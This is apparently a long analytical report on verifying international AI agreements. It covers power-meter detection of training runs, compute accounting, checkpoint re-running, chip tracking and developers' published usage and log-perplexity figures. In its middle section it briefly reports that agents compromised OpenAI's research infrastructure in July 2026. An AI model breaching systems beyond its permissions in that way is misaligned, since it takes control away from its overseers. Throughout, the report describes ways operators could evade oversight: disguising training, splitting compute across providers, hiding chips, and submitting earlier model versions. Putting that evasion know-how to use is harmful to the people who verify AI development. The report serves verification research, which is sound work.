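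This method detected at least 96% of training runs at every level of frequency drift tested, with the threshold set to allow false alarms in 1% of windows. It needs only two meter readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less.

The researchers also tried eight kinds of disguise, and only one often defeated the method. In its strongest form, that disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute windows. In a small real training run, it required 93% more computation to reach the same prediction error, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the settings in the operator's favour. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger than the one they trained, so the extra computation required at that scale could be quite different.

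### Why most alarms could be false

Rahman and Tajdari report a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06% for a single 30-second window. Whether an inspector can rely on an alarm also depends on how common undeclared training is.

Suppose that an inspector checks one window from each of 10,000 jobs, none of which the operator has declared as training, and that 1 in 100 of them is training anyway:

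| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everything else | 303 | 9,597 | 9,900 |
| Total | 402 | 9,598 | 10,000 |

Only 99 of the 402 alarms, about a quarter, are true. The detector catches almost all undeclared training, but other jobs are so much more common that false alarms from a small share of them outnumber the true alarms. The share of alarms that are true would rise to 78% if 1 job in 10 were undeclared training, and fall to 3% if 1 in 1,000 were. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97% of alarms were true, because more than half of their runs were training.

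An inspector with 402 alarms can investigate those jobs further instead of all 10,000. But an agreement should not treat a single alarm as proof of a violation. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask the operator for an explanation.

### What a day of watching changes

Training runs last for days or months, so an inspector can look more than once. In the example above, suppose the inspector acts only if two windows from the same job both raise an alarm. If errors in the two windows were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.0306 × 0.0306, or about 0.09%, while the detection rate would barely change. About 91% of the remaining alarms would then be true.

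However, the errors are probably not independent. An inference job that looks like training for 30 seconds may well look like it for the next 30 seconds. Repeating the measurement therefore removes false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by the nature of the job.

Repetition also creates more chances for a false alarm. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a facility with no undeclared training would produce about three false alarms a day at a rate of 1% per window. An inspector who waited for the first alarm would have a 94% chance of getting one each day from an innocent operator. Kimpson and colleagues therefore add up the evidence over the day. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run, and convert the comparison into a number:

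evidence from one window = 1 ÷ (2√p)

Here p is roughly the share of the training-free windows that scored at least as high. A window that ranks in the middle gives 0.7, and one that just makes the top 1% gives 5. The inspector multiplies these numbers as the windows come in and raises an alarm once the product passes 1,000. Five windows in a row at the edge of the top 1% would be enough, since 5⁵ is 3,125. If there is no training, each number averages 1, so the product has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, no matter how long the inspector watches.

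Under the strongest disguise, which hid most of the individual windows, this procedure flagged 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It also flagged 3 of 2,000 simulated facilities that had no hidden run, in line with the intended false-alarm rate. If 1 facility in 100 were hiding training this way, about nine in ten alarms would be correct, compared with a quarter in the earlier example. Almost all of the 13% of runs still undetected after a day would have stayed undetected however long monitoring continued, because their windows looked no more like training than windows from other computing do.

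The guarantee of 1 in 1,000 holds only if false alarms in different windows are independent, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true in a real facility. Equipment with a regular cycle could trigger the detector all day, and multiplying the evidence would then make the inspector increasingly confident of a false conclusion. The researchers suggest keeping a list of such sources for each site, as physicists do when searching for gravitational waves. That would require access to the site, and an operator who knew the list could try to exploit it.

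### From test bench to data centre

Nobody has yet published a test of these methods on a frontier training run. Rahman and Tajdari used single machines with at most eight GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, as did Kimpson, who ran a model of 168 million parameters. The facility study is entirely simulated, and its inference model has never been compared with real measurements. Ko and Zhu couldn't check their training model quantitatively either, because operators treat such measurements as proprietary. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also reports a lack of real-world data.

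In one respect, the small experiments may make detection look harder than it is. When Rahman and Tajdari spread disguised training over several GPUs, they detected at least 99.6% of it, because communication between the chips provided additional signals. Kimpson and colleagues report that the cycle changed the power draw of a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, by only about 0.4%. Most of the swing in power draw at a large site comes from thousands of chips pausing together.

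However, operators have a good engineering reason to remove those swings, because they can disturb the electricity grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that Southern Company, an American utility, limits regular swings to 10 megawatts in the frequency range that includes the training cycle, well below what a run on 100,000 chips could produce. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster, and EasyRider is a proposal for rack equipment that hides the swings from the grid. A facility meter might therefore register nothing unusual even at a site that is not trying to hide its training. An inspector could get around smoothing equipment by placing the meter between it and the chips, but this means going further into the building and probably installing more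 meters.

Real inference is also more varied than the inference in these experiments. Large batches of offline work, such as evaluating a model on thousands of questions, can have a regular cycle. When Kimpson and colleagues gave their simulated detectors a periodic inference load, the detectors classified it as training at least 97% of the time. A false-alarm rate of 1% or 3% is therefore best treated as specific to the experiment's mix of jobs, and an inspector would have to measure it again at each site.

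### What an alarm says about capability

These methods can detect the steps of training, but not whether those steps improved the model. Both Kimpson's detector and the simulated facility detectors flag a run that completes every step and then discards all changes to the model. More importantly, successful and failed runs produce the same repeating pattern in the readings. The detectors would have flagged the training of both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and the power trace would not have shown which model was better at coding.

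Power readings are also a poor way of measuring how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A power meter measures only how much power the chips draw. The energy per operation depends on the data, the number format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls, so the same reading is compatible with very different amounts of work. On A100 chips, the researchers found that in the worst case a power trace couldn't rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. An operator may not be able to reach this upper bound, but the researchers demonstrated a way to hide 41%. Under the most restrictive conditions on the operator, which include letting the inspector rerun the declared work, the upper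 bound falls to 5.9%. At a site that could do 10^26 FLOP in a month, that is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which could still be enough for a substantial round of reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning alternates between inference, while the model attempts tasks, and updates to the model's parameters. None of these experiments tested it as a separate category, so it is also unclear how a detector would classify it. If a capability gain comes from more computation per answer, there is no training to detect.

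A frontier developer trains models almost all the time, so a training alarm at its main sites would usually be correct but give the inspector no new information. The methods seem more useful where training isn't supposed to happen, such as a data centre declared as serving customers only, or a cloud account whose holder claims to be running a finished model. An alarm there would at least show that the declaration needs explaining. The inspector would then need the compute log and the developer's own test results to find out whether any training had produced a better model.

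## Whether a developer's compute account is complete

An inspector has to know whether a developer's compute log leaves anything out. In compute accounting, the developer has to show that its declared jobs leave too few chip-hours for a hidden training run. This is similar to how nuclear inspectors balance a plant's stock of uranium.

This argument depends on three conditions, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues distinguish in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*: the declared jobs ran as described, known data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and there are no hidden data centres. A developer with something to hide will break whichever condition is hardest to check, so the account is only about as reliable as the weakest of the three checks.

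### A balance of chip-hours

Here is a month's balance for two invented fleets, one a hundred times the size of the other:

| Chip-hours in 30 days | 5,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 3,600,000 | 360,000,000 |
| Declared training and experiments | 2,000,000 | 200,000,000 |
| Declared inference | 1,200,000 | 120,000,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | 292,000 | 29,200,000 |
| Unexplained | 108,000 | 10,800,000 |

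Both developers have failed to explain 3% of their chip-hours. With chips that peak at 10^15 FLOP per second and run at 40% utilisation, the small fleet's unexplained chip-hours could supply about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. The large fleet's unexplained chip-hours could supply 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a training run above the threshold.

An inspector should therefore set the tolerance in chip-hours rather than as a percentage. To rule out even a 10^24 FLOP round of reinforcement learning in the large fleet, the remainder must stay below about 700,000 chip-hours a month, or 0.2% of the fleet's total. Remainders also accumulate, because a developer can save a half-trained model and continue the next month. Over a year, a steady 3% of the large fleet comes to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

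Developers probably already have most of the figures needed for a compute account. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects frontier companies to track compute meticulously to control costs and plan infrastructure, since a pre-training run requires months of planning and reserved hardware. It expects sorting that compute into categories of use to be harder. The categories matter because a shift from serving customers to internal inference could mean that models are doing more of the developer's own research.

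### How many chip-hours a job should take

The subtraction is valid only if the declared jobs needed the chip-hours the developer attributes to them. A developer that overstates a job's needs can use the spare chips for something else. A job's real needs are hard to judge because utilisation ranges from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the engineering.

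Baker and colleagues describe three ways to handle this. The simplest is to assume that the developer ran the job efficiently:

chip-hours credited = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

If a run used 7.2 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, an inspector who assumes 50% will calculate that it needed only 5.8 million, and a fifth of an honest developer's chip-hours will seem unexplained. If the inspector assumes 40% but the developer has secretly reached 50%, the developer could use 1.4 million chip-hours for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector could help an honest developer reach the assumed efficiency, though between rival states this would mean handing over technology.

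Another way is to estimate the number of operations from power draw, but the A100 experiments described above suggest that power draw gives only a loose bound on that number. The last way is to compare each job's pattern of power and data traffic with the pattern expected of it. This is a more detailed form of workload classification, and nobody yet knows how easily an operator could compress a job while keeping its pattern.

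The rules for counting compute also leave room for dispute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities create loopholes in laws based on compute, and they propose seven principles for closing them. In distillation, for example, two honest accountants could disagree about whether to count the teacher model's compute toward the student's total.

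### Checks on the declared jobs

The basic check is a registry of jobs. A cloud provider can build one from the allocation and billing records it already keeps. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that the provider compare each customer's total in the registry with the hours it billed. Billing is useful evidence because customers have a reason to object to being charged for hours they never used. A developer that owns its chips has no such bills, so an outsider has less to compare the registry with.

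*Re-running* tests whether a job in the registry produced the result the developer claims. During training, a developer regularly saves *checkpoints*, snapshots of the model's parameters. The inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the segment of training between them on a trusted machine, and checks whether training from the first produces the second. If 3% of the segments in a record are false, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one false segment.

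Random sampling works badly when the false part of a record is small but important. Someone who joined the records of several runs into one would leave errors only at the joins, and the sample would probably miss them. Baker and colleagues would add tests of every segment that take little compute, such as checking that the model has retained the data it was just trained on. Another defence is to require the developer to use the training data in a random order that the inspector can verify. But this doesn't suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it trains, and many recent capability gains came from reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments.

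A developer won't send its best model to an inspector's laboratory, so re-running also requires a machine that both sides trust. The inspector could supply and guard the machine while the developer controls everything that leaves the room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order". *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) instead proposes that each side provide machines it trusts and that the two sides compare results.

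Sampling also fails if the developer can write the records after learning which ones the inspector wants. *Cryptographic commitments* prevent this. A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string, and any change to the file changes the string completely. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "hello" gives a string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

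A developer could hash its compute log every day and give the hash to an outside inspector. The inspector can't reconstruct the log from the hash, provided that the log contains something unguessable, such as a long random number. If the inspector later sees the log, they can hash it again to check whether anyone has altered it. Each day's file can also include the previous day's hash, so that changing an old entry would change every later hash. Engineers have used hashes this way for decades, and a developer could start immediately at little cost.

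To deal with entries that were false from the start, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. This would make it much harder to invent a job, but it needs equipment on the data centre's connection that the operator can't bypass.

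The most direct evidence would come from chips that sign their own records. Each chip would use a secret key to sign a statement about the code it ran and the data it processed. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. The second processor could certify, for example, that a model took fewer than a given number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number. The enclosure would wipe the key if someone tried to open it.

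Nvidia and other chip designers sell or have announced *confidential computing*, which encrypts data in use and can sign some statements about a job. But according to Petrie and colleagues, in April 2025 it did not yet cover jobs that use several GPUs, as every large training run does. Such features also have a poor security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024.

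An operator can withhold a signed record even if the chip is perfectly secure. Baker and colleagues suggest that each record could include the number of chip-hours it covers, so a missing record would leave some chip-hours unaccounted for.

### One run divided among several providers

A cloud provider can check its own account and still miss a run that the developer has divided among several providers. *Compute structuring* means splitting or altering computing jobs to avoid regulation, much as some people split bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, ask whether providers could notice it. They make five assumptions:

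- Fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run.
- Providers can measure each job's computation, duration and data traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. If evasion would stretch the run beyond three years, Seferis and Fist count that as success, because the frontier will have moved on.

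The method first compares each job's total computation, computation per second and traffic between machines with separate thresholds. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only some of them counts as potential training. If the law's limit is 10^26 operations, the suggested threshold for a single job is 10^24, so that the method still detects pieces of a larger run.

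For each customer, the method then adds up suspicious jobs that follow one another and simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If a combined total or speed is too high, an inspector investigates. The speed threshold is fairly strict. Finishing 10^26 operations in three years requires about 10^18 operations per second, which 2,600 of the chips in the earlier examples could provide at 40% utilisation.

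Seferis and Fist conclude that this would catch every kind of structuring they list except one. They reason that disguise can add activity to a job but can't remove the computation, speed and traffic that training needs. They had no data on frontier jobs to test this reasoning, so they report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. A busy inference service could easily exceed one of the thresholds. They accept such false alarms because only a few customers work at this scale, which is reasonable if inspections are cheap and the customers will tolerate them.

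Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if developers could train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end. In experiments they cite, researchers cut communication between sites about 500-fold, but the models had at most a billion parameters and were trained on four servers of eight chips each. Seferis and Fist argue that at frontier scale, even a thousandth of the usual traffic would still be large and would recur at regular intervals.

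The method also depends on providers sharing data. If a developer rents a third of its chips from each of three companies, each company sees only a modest-sized customer. Working out the total requires all three companies' records and a way to recognise that the accounts belong to the same developer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also expects that providers would need a platform for sharing information. Seferis and Fist say that such sharing exists only in part and that the main obstacles are political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. They propose replacing names with customer identifiers to protect privacy.

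### Chips missing from the account

Purchase records are the best place to start looking for undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

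Identifying who owns chips is easier than finding where they are housed. Epoch located the sites of only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites and relied on public sources. Governments could do better, and a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have them obtain several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors and compare these with the declared clusters.

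Electricity use narrows the search for large data centres because, according to the draft treaty, a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Other industries use as much, so under the draft, inspectors might visit aluminium smelters to check that none has become a data centre. A visit would show this clearly, because racks and cooling equipment are unmistakable from inside.

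Satellites can find data centres by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this works reliably for sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may fail for smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s can do about 10^25 FLOP in a month, so a site at the limit of satellite detection could train a model that reaches the EU's threshold before the next monthly account. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that even an underwater site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible, though only under demanding conditions, and describes ordinary industrial buildings as easier to use for concealment.

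Training across many sites makes this problem worse, because each site can be smaller. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, and recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Such tracking is plausible because the supply chain is narrow. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Tracking would cover new chips, but inspectors would still have to find the millions already sold.

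Most of these studies assume that a government is helping to hide the chips, and that the chipmaker, the cloud provider and the developer may all be helping too. A company that wants to hide a capability gain from its regulator usually has no such help. Its suppliers keep invoices, its utility meters its electricity, and its financial auditors check its spending. Omitting a large cluster from its compute account would therefore require many outsiders to keep quiet or make the same mistake.

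### How soon, and at what cost

The optimistic case rests on having several independent checks. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which could in principle verify the whole account without the others:

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of each job | Insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Matching the data to declared jobs is an unsolved problem |
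| Sensors | Power and other readings, combined with re-running | Imprecise, and needs trusted machines |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Staff whose accounts conflict | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and any of them might have noticed a false account. This protection will weaken if AI systems take over more of the research. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the three technical layers until much more research and testing is done.

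*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is similarly optimistic, concluding that states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, given enough political will and access. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. Most of the other methods need years of research, although engineers could probably design and test one version of Petrie and colleagues' proposed device in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. Cankaya's system is also meant for quick installation in existing data centres, but in June 2026 its design was still at the working-paper stage and had not been agreed.

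Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing all 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count would cost about $600 billion. External devices avoid this expense, but a thorough system might need one for every chip. A single network tap could also fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to keep only a sample of the data. By comparison, Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million of grants in 2024 for research on devices of the kind Petrie and colleagues propose.

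Koopmanschap and Barten mainly doubt that inspectors could find hidden chips. They think inspectors could control the declared sites, by cutting the power if necessary, and track new chips from the handful of factories that make them. But as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, inspectors would have to find smaller hidden sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail before the other controls do. They leave out legal, commercial and political obstacles, so the outlook in practice could be worse.

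The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Baker and colleagues accept that no system could hold back a fixed level of capability forever, and think it should monitor the frontier. They also say that external devices work best where a small undeclared share of computation would do little harm. That share shrinks every year as training methods improve. If the methods become three times as efficient annually, the undeclared share of the 500,000-chip fleet's computation that could conceal the equivalent of this year's 10^24 FLOP round of reinforcement learning falls from 0.2% to less than 0.07% within a year.

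## What developers' own usage and training figures have revealed

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how their staff use AI models, and OpenAI also published a record of how well its models had learned to predict text. The companies chose which figures to publish from their internal logs, but readers can sometimes work out more from those figures than the companies stated.

### A jump in spending per researcher

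On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) charted how much inference its researchers use each day through coding agents, which are models that write and run code. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures are what customers would have paid for the same tokens, not what OpenAI spent.

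The investor Tomasz Tunguz reads the median as $14 a day in late March. In a blog post also titled *Research acceleration*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes it reaching about $150 by June, staying between $150 and $165 into July, and then climbing steeply to roughly $600 in August. His best guess was that the climb happened because staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

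If he is right, the chart shows an internal deployment about five weeks before the public release began. He made the guess after that release, but a regulator who received the same figures every week might have uncovered the model while it was still hidden.

The median barely moves when only a few people change what they do, so a jump this large means that something changed for a good share of the research staff. A model that OpenAI had restricted to 30 people would have left the median almost unchanged.

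OpenAI also reported that its research staff use 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The figure measures how long agents ran, not how much useful work they did, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as more than three days of research output per human day. As Tunguz points out, an agent can work for 24 hours while a person works for eight, so one agent per researcher, running day and night, would reach about the same figure.

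### What else could have caused it

Astra existed in some form by late July, because OpenAI's chart of training compute includes reinforcement learning on Astra-class models from 20 July. But a model can be in training without most staff having access to it, and several other things changed at about the same time.

Price is one possible explanation for the jump in spending. The dollar figure is tokens multiplied by price, so it could quadruple because researchers used four times as many tokens, or because they used the same number from a model that costs four times as much. The more expensive model could be Astra, in which case Willison would be right even if nobody worked any differently. It could also be GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, which came out shortly before the jump. OpenAI then updated GPT-5.6 in August, while spending was still rising.

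Another possible explanation is spare compute. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. If staff had been having to ration their use of agents, the idle chips could have removed that limit. This explanation fits the timing as well as Willison's does.

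OpenAI's figures for August show how quickly it finds other uses for chips. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra further because of early evidence of dangerous cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages cover only training, so they don't show whether any chips went to researchers' agents.

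The August restrictions also count somewhat against Willison's guess that Astra caused the jump in spending. OpenAI required Astra to run in higher-security environments from 7 August. If Astra had caused the jump, spending would probably have dipped or levelled off then, but it seems to have kept climbing. The restrictions may have mainly affected training, not researchers' everyday use.

Spending could also have risen because of new tools or changed habits. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) found that the median researcher produced 56 times as many output tokens in June as in the previous November, so use was growing fast well before July. More researchers were also running four or more agents at once, including "subagents" that other agents launch. A software update that made subagents easier to launch could multiply token use suddenly. New habits usually spread gradually,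 so they explain the growth up to June better than they explain a steep rise after a flat month. The July incident may also have created work, since teams had to rebuild their workflows in a more secure environment and probably used agents to do it.

Finally, the jump could come from a change in what OpenAI counts. OpenAI says its figures cover most but not all agent use, because researchers' tools change so quickly. If it started counting a popular tool in late July, the figures would rise even if agent use hadn't grown.

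The post also measures capability more directly, by how often agents succeed at tasks of a given difficulty. Success rates generally rose, although more than half of the successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But these data run only from January to July, ending just as spending starts to rise sharply, so they can't show whether the agents that researchers used in August were any better.

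### How far the jump should move a reader

A reader can combine these considerations by using odds:

odds after seeing the jump = odds before × (chance of the jump if the guess is true ÷ chance of the jump if it is false)

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a reader who hasn't seen the chart thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that most researchers gained access to Astra in late July. Suppose also that such a jump had a 60% chance of happening if they did and a 15% chance if they didn't. The jump is then four times as likely if Willison's guess is right, so seeing it raises the reader's estimate to 50% (odds of 4 to 4).

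The 15% is the chance of the jump if the guess is false, so it has to cover every other explanation. It should rise when the reader learns that OpenAI had paused training and launched new models. At 40%, the jump is only 1.5 times as likely if the guess is true as if it is false. The reader might then decide that the continued climb after 7 August is half as likely if the guess is true, which would halve the ratio to 0.75.

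| What the reader takes into account | Ratio | Chance that the guess is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 20% |
| The jump alone | 4 | 50% |
| The training pause and the new GPT-5.6 models | 1.5 | 27% |
| The climb after 7 August | 0.75 | 16% |

These numbers leave the reader slightly less convinced than at the start. Someone who thinks developers nearly always give staff a new model about a month before release might start at 50%, and a ratio of 1.5 would raise that to 60%. But most of that confidence would come from knowing how developers usually behave, so the chart adds little support for Willison's guess, plausible as it is.

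OpenAI could settle the question in an afternoon. A log of internal requests would need to record the time, the user, the exact model version, the number of tokens, the price applied, the version of the tool, and which agent (if any) launched the request. Each explanation would leave a different pattern:

| Explanation | What the log would show |
|---|---|
| Staff gained access to Astra | A new model version appears for many users in late July and accounts for most of the extra tokens |
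| A dearer model | Spending rises much faster than tokens |
| Spare compute | Usage limits go up soon after 20 July, and use of older models rises too |
| New tools | The rise begins with a software update, and each user's request launches more subagents |
| Changed habits | Use rises at different times for different people, with the same models and tools |
| A change in counting | A tool appears in the data with many established users on its first day |

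The model version is the most valuable of these fields. If OpenAI had published the chart in tokens, with a separate line for each model, readers would not have had to guess, but competitors would also have learned when each model became available internally.

### A series that tracks pre-training

Two months later, OpenAI published a figure that bears more directly on how good its models are. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released its history of log-perplexity scores in a post for OpenAI titled *Perplexity and Intelligence*. To calculate the score, a developer runs a model over text that it didn't train on and notes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens:

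log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. All the scores below except the last come from OpenAI. The probabilities are calculated from the formula, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
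| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| A newer, unreleased model | reportedly 0.73 | 48% |

The differences look small because the score is an average per token, but they compound over a longer text. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a 100-token passage about 3 million times more probable.

Pachocki argues that these drops came with big leaps in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step. When OpenAI switched to the 0.76 model, mathematical problems that its staff had thought about for years began to be solved one after another. The series also suggests that progress sped up sharply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only in small part to AI doing the research, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent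 models.

Before that, the series had been almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5. During that time, Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 142.7 for o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025.

The two measures diverged because the gains came mainly from post-training, which log-perplexity doesn't capture. Learning to work through a problem in many steps makes a model better at reaching the right answer, but no better at predicting text that others wrote. Pachocki acknowledges this drawback. Anyone tracking only this measure would therefore have missed the arrival of reasoning models, arguably the largest capability gain of the period.

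Pre-training may also have improved somewhat during the flat stretch. Mowshowitz passes on a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer one has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If it needed 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the text exactly as well as GPT-4 would score 1.01 instead of 0.91, so a model that scored 0.91 would be an improvement.

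The scores also depend on the test data. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the models had to predict a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki chose this snapshot because OpenAI relies on it most, but concedes that it is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. Training on more code could also improve a model's score without making it better at, say, biology. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, a possibility Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

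It is also unclear how much a given drop in the score matters, because nobody knows how much of the error is unavoidable. If the lowest possible score on OpenAI's code were 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable error. If it were 0.3, the same drop would remove about an eighth. Pachocki expects the score to improve more slowly as models approach the lowest possible value, while each small gain corresponds to a larger leap in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* similarly compares log-loss to reaction time in people, which is correlated with intelligence but doesn't change in equal steps with it. The essay raises similar doubts about Epoch's index, so checking the score against that index doesn't fully solve the problem.

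Readers could not work out what a model can do from even a perfect score. Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects the next transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Mowshowitz also questions whether the lower score led to the mathematical results, since everything about these models was improving at the same time.

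The published series is still one of the few cases in which a developer has given the public a number for an unreleased model. The reported 0.73 suggests that OpenAI has improved its pre-training again, but it doesn't show whether the finished model can do anything new.

### A common limit on the score

Pachocki wants developers to publish their scores and also agree on a limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitoring*, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Further limits and milestones would follow.

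Pachocki's proposal is still an outline. PYMNTS, a business news site, notes that he set no first limit and no date. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that he also didn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it.

Developers can get around a limit on training compute by training more efficiently, but not a limit on log-perplexity, because a more efficiently trained model still gets a lower score. An employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers log-perplexity to compute for this reason, although he isn't sure it is exactly the right measure. The test also takes very little computation, and an inspector with access to a model could run it on a text the developer has never seen.

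The flat years show the main weakness of Pachocki's proposal, which is that a developer could keep its base model just above the limit and continue to improve it through reinforcement learning, better tools and more computation per answer. The proposal's "other measurements" would have to catch those gains, but he doesn't specify those measurements. The inspector would also depend on the developer to hand over its best model, and a developer that wanted to pass could submit a version from earlier in training.

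Comparing different companies' models is difficult but possible if the companies cooperate. Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the scores are directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called this a special case. He suggested that other comparisons might have to use bits per byte, which divides the total prediction error by the length of the text in bytes, removing most of the tokenizer's effect. Companies would still need a test set that none of them had trained on.

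Anthropic had not published its scores when Mowshowitz wrote, possibly for legal reasons. It had recently listed its shares and was in a legally restricted "quiet period" until 14 December. During that period, disclosing a new technical figure could expose it to lawsuits from investors. A company's silence while its rivals publish is therefore weak evidence that it is hiding something.

### How much research Anthropic's models lead

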